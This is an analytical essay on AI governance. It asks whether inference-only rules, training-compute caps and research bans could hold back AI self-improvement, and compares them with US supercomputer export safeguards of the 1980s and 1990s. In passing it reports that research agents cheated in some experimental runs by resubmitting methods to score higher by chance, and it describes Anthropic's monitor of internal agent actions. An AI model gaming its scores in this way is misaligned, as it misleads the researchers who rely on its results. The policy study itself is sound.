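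The best human Go players have Elo ratings in the low 3,000s. The final network had a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. So distillation never captured all of the gain from amplification. But it did raise the network's play without search from random to professional strength, and each improvement in the network made the next search better.

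### What replaces the winning rule in a language model?

The loop needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and in Go the rules provide it. A simple count at the end of the game shows who won, takes almost no compute, is never wrong, and works as well for a superhuman game as for a beginner's. The search can also compute exactly which position follows each move. Self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, so the program never runs out of suitably difficult games.

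Language models have something similar only where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Even there, someone has to supply new problems at the right level, and tests for code can miss mistakes. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them over several rounds, and keeping only those that score best for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. A model would have to score them, and its scores can be wrong.

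A checker's small error rates matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.95p / (0.95p + b(1 − p)).

| Model's chance of a right answer | Accepted answers that are right, if b = 0.1% | If b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |
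| 1% | 91% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 2% |

A checker that accepts one wrong answer in twenty is fine for problems that the model gets right half the time. On problems that it solves once in a hundred attempts, where there is most to gain, five-sixths of the new training examples would be wrong. Repetition can make this worse, because each round trains the model to produce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. With a perfect checker (b = 0), every accepted answer is right, however hard the problem is. The loop is therefore most likely to work in mathematics and programming, where checkers come closest to perfect.

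In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a training loop on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote many solutions, a program kept those with correct answers, and the model trained on them. Mathematics scores kept rising for more than one round. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and further training lowered the scores. The researchers thought this was due to overfitting on a small set of problems. The result is modest compared with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving for weeks, but the models and methods are now old.

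### Could the gains compound?

Ord's case rests on the same loop, with long reasoning in place of the tree search. Each new model would learn to reach its predecessor's conclusions without the long reasoning. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run, and the final model could be very capable even without extra run-time compute. He thinks this would arguably be recursive self-improvement, and that it could apply to general intelligence, unlike earlier examples in narrow fields.

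He says it isn't at all clear that it would work. The gains might flatten early, each round might need a larger model to learn the new skill, or there might be too many rounds, each too slow. Engineering problems could take years to solve. He considers AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept because a small team went far beyond the previous best in a short time.

Much depends on whether amplification keeps reaching answers that the earlier model could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that training only made the models quicker to find answers they could already reach. If that result held generally,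 a model that learned only from its own best answers would soon stop improving. Models that learned from a stronger teacher did solve new problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) found a different result for reinforcement learning. After much longer training on more varied tasks, the model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. This suggests that the limit in the earlier study came at least partly from short training, but the gains in both studies are small compared with what Ord has in mind.

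Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data on released models, which show that models are shrinking and that the cost of reaching a given test score is falling. His estimates of the fall in cost range from a factor of 27 to a factor of 32,000 a year depending on the method, so the exact rate is very uncertain. He concludes that the preconditions are "clearly in place" but that the data can't show whether any laboratory is running the loop. The trends also have a simpler explanation, which is that companies with many users want cheap models whether or not they train on the output.

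DeepSeek reports completing one turn of the loop as a stage in making R1. A model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning wrote answers, and DeepSeek selected the good ones. It then trained its base model, an earlier version of the same model, on the same 800,000 examples it used to train the six students. Nobody has published a case in which a large language model went through many such turns and kept improving the way AlphaGo Zero did.

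A strict inference-only rule would prevent even one full turn of the loop, but the MIRI draft's caps would allow several. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that trains twice on 4.3 billion tokens, each turn takes about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. That is about half the 10²² reporting threshold, and 19 turns would fit under the 10²³ cap. If the developer kept one answer in ten, generating the candidates would take another 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP of inference per turn. AlphaGo Zero went through a thousand turns or more, though each turn here involves much more training. But if the limits apply to each training run separately, rather than to a model's total training, they don't limit the number of turns.

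## Can AI research agents find better algorithms on inference hardware?

Distillation and run-time compute improve models with methods developers already have. Research agents might find new methods, and most of their work is inference. An agent needs only forward passes to propose an idea and write the code to test it, but running the experiment may involve training. An inference-only rule would hold agents back to the extent that testing their ideas requires training.

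| What the agent tries to improve | How it tests an idea | Strict inference-only rule | Training limits in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-level code, job scheduling, agent software | Runs the code and times or scores it | Allows the test | Don't apply |
| Training recipes, loss functions, choice of data | Makes many small training runs | Forbids the test | No report below 10²² FLOP |
| Designs whose advantage appears only in large models | Makes training runs close to the size of the best models | Forbids the test | Approval from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |

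### Faster code

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that needs no training runs for most of its work. The agent prompts two Gemini models with earlier programs. The faster model generates many changes, and the stronger one generates fewer but better ones. Evaluation programs then run and score each new version, and a selection procedure modelled on evolution picks programs for the next prompt.

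Google says the agent made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (A kernel is a short program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices.) Google also says the agent made another widely used kernel up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing.

The first result also shows how limited such gains can be. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than about 5%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect such progress to come in spurts. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, and the parts that the agent hasn't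 improved then take up most of the time.

An operator under an inference-only rule could use all of these gains at once. Code that doubles inference speed lets the same chips generate twice as many tokens. But each further capability gain from run-time compute requires multiplying the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens adds only a little to what a fixed model can do.

### Half-hour training runs

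To improve how models learn, an agent usually has to train something, though it may be very small. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that make models safer. For each of ten faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent could train a small open model, typically with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their code and scores. They could not use text from a stronger model as training data, so the gains could not come from distillation.

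For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also had 28 researchers with experience in AI safety propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours per fault. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising ideas.

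These experiments used very little training compute. An H200 does arithmetic at about the speed of an H100, so a half-hour run on one chip uses at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. All 150 attempts together would total at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could make 768 such runs a day, although the agents themselves would need inference chips elsewhere.

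The agents were working on safety, but a search for more capable models could use the same procedure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that have used it this way. In one, Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human speed record for training a small language model. Each of these projects gave the agents a number to improve. Chen and colleagues also had to exclude the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

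### Questions without a score

Much AI research doesn't start with a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

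Both authors rejected the agents' papers. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and it scored 2 out of 6. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables was given earlier, and it scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' early ideas also resembled those of the human authors.

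But the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

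Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave similar results, so the failures weren't specific to one model. Newer models may already do better. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. If most of it is improving measurable scores, Chen and colleagues' result is the more informative.

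### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about themselves

The companies have better information about their own research, but outsiders can't check most of it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much AI contributes to its research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level (AL4), the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. No measured area had reached AL5.

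Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. It says 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Even if accurate, the 26% share of work would not show how much faster Anthropic's research now goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to internal data as its employees have, which could eventually allow an independent check.

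OpenAI said in a September post, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Both companies describe agents that carry out research under supervision, which is consistent with the strengths and weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found.

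### Can more research labour make up for fewer experiments?

Under an inference-only rule, agents could provide a lot of research labour but would have little or no compute for training experiments. Economists have studied a milder case, in which AI multiplies a company's research labour while its supply of chips stays the same.

Those who expect labour to substitute for compute argue that a larger research staff would choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics argue that every idea eventually needs an expensive test, so extra researchers would end up waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is right. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and AI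 then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Effective research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 35 |
| 0.5 | About 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no rise) |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On that evidence σ is 2.58, so computing and researchers are good substitutes. But models also grew, and the cost of an experiment near the size of the best model rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

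The data aren't good enough to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doesn't resolve this because it examines when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out both experimental and training compute. Its author notes that either could still be the bottleneck.

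The sceptics' case is weaker under a fixed cap on training than it is for today's companies, at least for developers trying to get the most out of a permitted run. Frontier experiments came to need more compute because the largest training runs kept growing. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, an experiment at a hundredth of that size stays at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in about a week. The sceptics' case is strongest under a complete ban on training, which rules out even the half-hour runs that Chen and colleagues' agents needed.

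### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research gain from a more capable model) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

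They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last number at 6.5, meaning that making training e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by 6.5 points. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

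The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had by then gained about 16 points since February 2025, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

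That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is the lowest of the paper's three main estimates, and the highest is a tenfold gain a year for the whole process of building a model. With the highest estimate and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, each point would be worth about 4%, well below either threshold. The paper is therefore better evidence about which quantities to measure than about whether the companies already have a self-sustaining loop.

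A strict inference-only rule breaks this loop whatever the numbers are, because better training methods can't improve the agents until someone trains a new model. Until then, only faster code and better agent software could improve the agents' own work, and Cunningham and colleagues expect gains to stall if AI improves only some of the algorithms. Under a cap, developers could train each new generation of agents in a permitted run, so the loop could continue.

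### How a threefold yearly gain wears down a fixed limit

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, while the limit on training stays at 10²⁴ FLOP. After one year, the largest permitted run would match one that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about what DeepSeek-V3 needed. After three years it would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and after five years one of 2.4 × 10²⁶. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the MIRI draft's current reporting threshold.

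The rate matters a great deal over several years. Cunningham and colleagues list these estimates:

| Yearly gain | What it covers | What a 10²⁴ run matches after five years, in today's FLOP | Years until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, frontier models | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
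| 3.5 times | The whole process | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 10 times | The whole process | 10²⁹ | 2 |

All of these rates come from a period when both research staff and chips were growing quickly. In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, with a return to research of 1 and constant research effort, efficiency grows linearly instead of multiplying each year. If it started growing at the threefold rate, it would be about 6.5 times its initial level after five years, compared with 243 times if the growth compounded. Under an agreement, the threefold rate would continue only if research effort kept growing, which a growing population of agents could make possible.

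Evidence also suggests that many gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested explained a gain of less than 10 times, and adding others from the literature brought the total for small models to less than 100 times.

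Most of the rest came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The most important was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which is harder to reach. They extrapolate that trend to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The switch and a better balance between model size and training text together account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation goes far beyond their experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million parameters.

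If this pattern continues, a cap on training compute would also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a point set by training compute. Small unreported runs would also catch up more slowly, perhaps in 11 years instead of four. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have caused the pattern by looking for methods that suit large runs, since their companies kept building larger ones. Under a cap, researchers and their agents would have a strong reason to look for methods that work below it, but we can't tell from historical rates how many such methods exist.

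### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also want to restrict research, because better algorithms can undo a limit on training. They describe these restrictions as narrow, covering only work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce the restrictions mainly through legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers.

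*Article VIII*, from a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a draft of such a rule. It covers improvements in how frontier models are made, if those improvements raise the models' capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers training across many locations or on consumer hardware, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to review. They could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do it.

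The words "deploy" and "use" cover much more than training, so this article could apply to a faster inference kernel. A limit on training would not, because the kernel needs no training run. The article could therefore cover the improvements that agents can already test most easily on inference hardware.

One objection to a ban is that governments can't police thought, and that much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary published mathematics. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. This is a result in pure mathematics, but AI developers also want kernels that multiply matrices faster. Mathematicians have worked on such problems for decades without any interest in AI, and a ban could not withdraw what they have already published.

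The notes to *Article VIII* cite precedents from American secrecy law. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, and the government has imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. But the doctrine's legal basis is uncertain even for nuclear weapons. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. AI research is also a much larger field than weapons design, and people have many more legitimate reasons to work in it.

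A research ban could still slow progress without controlling what people think. It could stop companies from hiring teams, paying for experiments and teaching the results. Limits on chips would still constrain ideas that need a large training run. The ban would do least to stop discoveries that one person can make and test cheaply.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project thinks algorithms are inherently hard to contain, so its plan requires companies to publish their research and limits what anyone may do with very large clusters. Publication should give companies less reason to race for discoveries, since they couldn't keep them to themselves, and it could let regulators see advances coming. Critics reply that it could also spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, where limits on large clusters would not apply. The disagreement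 is about how likely such an algorithm is, and Gundlach and colleagues' results make it look less likely but don't rule it out.

Research agents may be easier to restrict than human researchers, because they need chips that would already be supervised under an agreement, and everything they do passes through software. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by agents on the company's main internal platform before the action takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. But Anthropic built the monitor to catch dangerous behaviour, whereas enforcing a research ban would require distinguishing forbidden efficiency gains from ordinary programming, and the same change to a kernel could be either.

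## What did US safeguards on exported supercomputers achieve in the 1980s and 1990s?

From the mid-1980s, the United States sold supercomputers to some foreign buyers on condition that they used them only for approved work. India's weather service could use its machine to forecast the monsoon, but was not supposed to let anyone design missiles on it. An inference-only rule would put a similar condition on AI chips, because owners would keep the hardware but agree not to train models on it. The supercomputer sales are some evidence of how well one government can police another's use of a computer.

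*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, traces controls on computer exports back to the 1940s. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every sale of a computer to a communist country needed explicit approval. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which had begun to build comparable machines, agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. Goodman and colleagues think such controls make sense only if important military problems need very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and sellers can keep control of the machines. They think all three conditions held during the Cold War. Keeping control of the machines became much harder in the 1990s.

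### How officials measured a supercomputer

For the first seven years, the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and added new ones that exceeded 100 Mflops (100 million floating-point operations per second). In 1991 they replaced the list with a calculated figure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

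CTP was calculated from a machine's specifications. The formula took each processing element's speed at each type of operation, adjusted it for word length (the number of bits in the numbers it handled) and combined the results into one total. One Mtops is roughly one Mflops, but CTP also covers non-floating-point operations, so it can rate small office machines as well as scientific ones. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip had a CTP of 408 Mtops, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.

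Because CTP depended only on hardware, an exporter could calculate it before a sale without knowing what software the buyer would run. But it measured theoretical peak speed, and two machines with the same CTP could perform very differently on problems whose parts had to exchange a lot of data. The government eventually abandoned CTP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP gave clusters of cheap, widely sold processors the same rating as specially built machines that mattered more for national security.

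The table shows how the control line moved. From 1996 the line depended on which of four tiers the government had placed the destination country in. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1, with no licence requirement. China, India, Russia, Israel and 46 others were in tier 3, and tier 4 was under a virtual embargo.

| Date | Control line | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About 100 Mflops, by named machine | US and Japanese exports |
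| 1991 | 195 Mtops | US and Japanese exports |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | US and Japanese exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 Mtops for military buyers (from January 2000), 12,300 for civilian ones | Tier 3 |
| Before 2006 | 190,000 Mtops | Nearly all countries |

By 1999, the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 63 times the 1991 supercomputer threshold. The last increase in the table, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department's export control office) describes as a rise from 28,000 Mtops, brought the threshold to almost 1,000 times the 1991 level.

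### Why the lines kept rising

A traditional supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and its maker built only a few, so a government could track each one. Personal computers sold in the millions through many dealers, and the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the first of them in January 1985. Workstations and servers fell in between. They became faster every year and used the same mass-produced processors as ordinary office machines. By the early 1990s, workstation makers found that their products counted as supercomputers.

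Goodman and colleagues estimated the power of the most powerful class of computer that a government could no longer control. They considered the machines' size, how many were sold, through how many channels, and how easily an owner could upgrade them. Their estimate was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, and they expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and over 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also asked American weapons designers and military users how much computing their work needed. One group of research uses began at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations at about 10,000. A control threshold of 7,000 Mtops would therefore have covered these uses for a year or two, until computers that governments could not control exceeded it.

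Two technical trends made this worse. Owners of the newer machines could add processor boards without the maker's help or knowledge, so a computer could leave the United States below the threshold and later exceed it. Owners could also connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. Five of the Pentium II machines add up to 2,000 Mtops, although a cluster is slower than that total when its machines have to communicate often.

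GAO thought the government had relaxed the controls too readily. It found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already impossible to control, and that nobody had assessed what China or Russia might do with them. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and the few foreign competitors were subject to their own countries' export controls. Russia had reportedly never built a computer faster than 2,000 Mtops. GAO was probably right that the thresholds could have stayed lower in 1996, but controls were becoming harder to maintain. By 1999 the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips of more than 2,000 Mtops to go on sale within months, and reported that the national security agencies could find no definitive line between military and civilian levels of computing.

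Trade was also a consideration. A 1993 government report on promoting exports had proposed a threshold of 2,000 Mtops, but negotiations with Japan that year reached only 1,500. The Federal Register notice of the January 1996 rule lists preserving the American computer industry among its goals, alongside national security.

Each rise in the threshold also reduced the number of machines under safeguards, because the safeguards were conditions of the export licence. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while exports grew several times over. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group that tracks arms-related trade, describes one result. A review group had voted against the sale of a Cray because American staff would not have been able to enter the Israeli site. Once machines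 below 7,000 Mtops no longer needed a security plan, the sale could go ahead even though the site was still closed to Americans.

### What a safeguard plan required

A safeguard plan was a document that the buyer signed as a condition of the licence. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* is a template from after 2006, since it uses the measure that replaced CTP, but most of its conditions also appear in the accounts of 1990s practice by GAO and by Goodman and colleagues. The buyer agreed to:

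- use the computer only for the approved purpose, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or chemical and biological weapons
- keep it in a secure building, with security monitoring around the clock
- give passwords only to users whom the security staff had accepted, and withdraw them from anyone who broke the conditions
- keep logs of use for at least two years
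- inspect programs where necessary and remove any that didn't fit the licence
- allow no remote use, resale or upgrade without American approval
- admit American inspectors at short notice and let them examine the programs, the logs and the list of users.

The strictness of US safeguards depended on the destination country, and Goodman and colleagues describe five levels in 1992. There were no controls between the United States and Japan, and few for close allies such as Britain. Sales to South Korea and Sweden required a safeguards plan, and sales to another group of countries also required a certificate from the importing government. Licences for countries such as Iran required every safeguard and were generally refused anyway. For some sales, the maker's employees helped carry out the safeguards. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that the security plan for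 a Cray at Israeli universities relied on Cray's staff having access to the machine.

The template requires approval for anyone with "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. People who only retrieve stored data, or enter transactions into an approved program, do not need approval. A bank could therefore buy a controlled computer and let its customers use it without naming them all to the US government. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, remote users with full computational access might each need an addendum to the plan.

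In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules still required safeguard plans for some computer sales.

### India's weather computer

India wanted a US supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon, but American officials worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The article described the planned sale as the first of such sensitive technology to a non-Western country.

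India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24. In October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, K. Natwar Singh, a minister in India's foreign ministry, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the smaller model met India's needs and used exactly the same technology and processors as the larger one.

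The United States therefore had two forms of protection, the machine's lower capacity, which applied to every program run on it, and supervision. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer was under direct American security at the forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994.

The supervision seems to have kept out at least some unapproved users. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery*, a press report that a Cray history site reposted in 2021, describes Cray officials' response to concerns about diversion. They pointed to complaints in the Indian press of "American highhandedness" because Indian aeronautical engineers had been refused access to the weather service's Cray. These complaints came from the Indian side, so they are more persuasive than an assurance from Cray, which had an interest in defending its sales. They don't show what the approved users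 ran on the machine.

Supervision of one computer also didn't extend to others in the same country. IBM installed a computer in India under licence in 1994, and it ran at 1.4 billion operations per second. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM upgraded it to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and 5.8 billion in June, both times without a licence and in apparent violation of the law. The US Customs Service opened an investigation. In 1998, GAO asked federal agencies whether countries of concern had increased the power of exported American machines in violation of the rules, and the agencies offered no evidence that they had.

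### China's weather computers

In late 1992, the US State and Commerce departments favoured selling a $2 million Cray supercomputer to China's national weather service, but the Pentagon opposed the sale. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported Senator Jesse Helms's complaint that the United States and its allies had never sold Beijing a computer capable of more than 70 million calculations per second. Cray replied that China would still have only about a twentieth of the computing power of advanced nations, and supporters of the sale said better forecasts would save lives.

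President Bush cleared the sale five days before he left office in January 1993, over objections from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies. According to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*, the computer, an M92, could do 650 million calculations per second and simulate nuclear reactions. Its speed was more than three times the supercomputer threshold of 195 Mtops, above which the agreement with Japan required strict safeguards for countries of national security concern.

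Accounts of other weather computers show more of what the monitoring involved. Tech Monitor reported that when the Hong Kong Observatory got a Cray, US conditions included a glazed wall, closed-circuit cameras running 24 hours a day and access for only a handful of cleared officers. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer who worked on forecasting, was among those banned from touching it. Later, IBM placed an employee at the China Meteorological Administration to watch over a system there, according to The Next Platform, and large IBM machines were likely to come with continuing monitoring.

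This close supervision burdened the forecasters, but it covered very few machines. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China, all without individual licences. At least one large machine went to an organisation linked to weapons work. Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reports that Silicon Graphics, an American workstation maker, sold a 16-processor machine to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes had worked on uranium enrichment and the effects of underground nuclear tests. Silicon Graphics called it the most powerful supercomputer of its type in China.

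Monitoring an exported weather computer is of limited value if a weapons designer can use another, unmonitored machine. How much the designer would gain from that machine is less clear. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarises, concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could use machines of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops, all below the 7,000-Mtops threshold for civilian buyers. A country building its first, simple weapon would need only personal computers.

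### The machines that reached Russian weapons laboratories

The best-known failures of the 1990s involved machines that never had a safeguard plan. IBM began negotiating with Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, in early 1995. *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (Arms Control Today, 1998) reports that IBM asked the Commerce Department in February 1996 for permission to sell one model of its RS/6000 computer, and that Commerce refused that October. IBM's Moscow subsidiary supplied the laboratory with 17 computers anyway, without a licence. Miller (1998), in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*, reports that the subsidiary told headquarters the computers were for oil field research. In its guilty plea, the subsidiary admitted that it had reason to believe they would help to design, build or test nuclear weapons.

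In September 1996, Silicon Graphics sent four machines worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian weapons laboratory, Arms Control Today reports. It had no licence for these either. A representative said the company hadn't known Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that in 1995 a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product line as the development of nuclear weapons. In January 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told the press that his ministry had imported both companies' machines.

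US authorities fined the sellers. A judge fined the IBM subsidiary $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000, the most it could impose (Bureau of Industry and Security, *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*, 1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, plus $182,000 for this and other violations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

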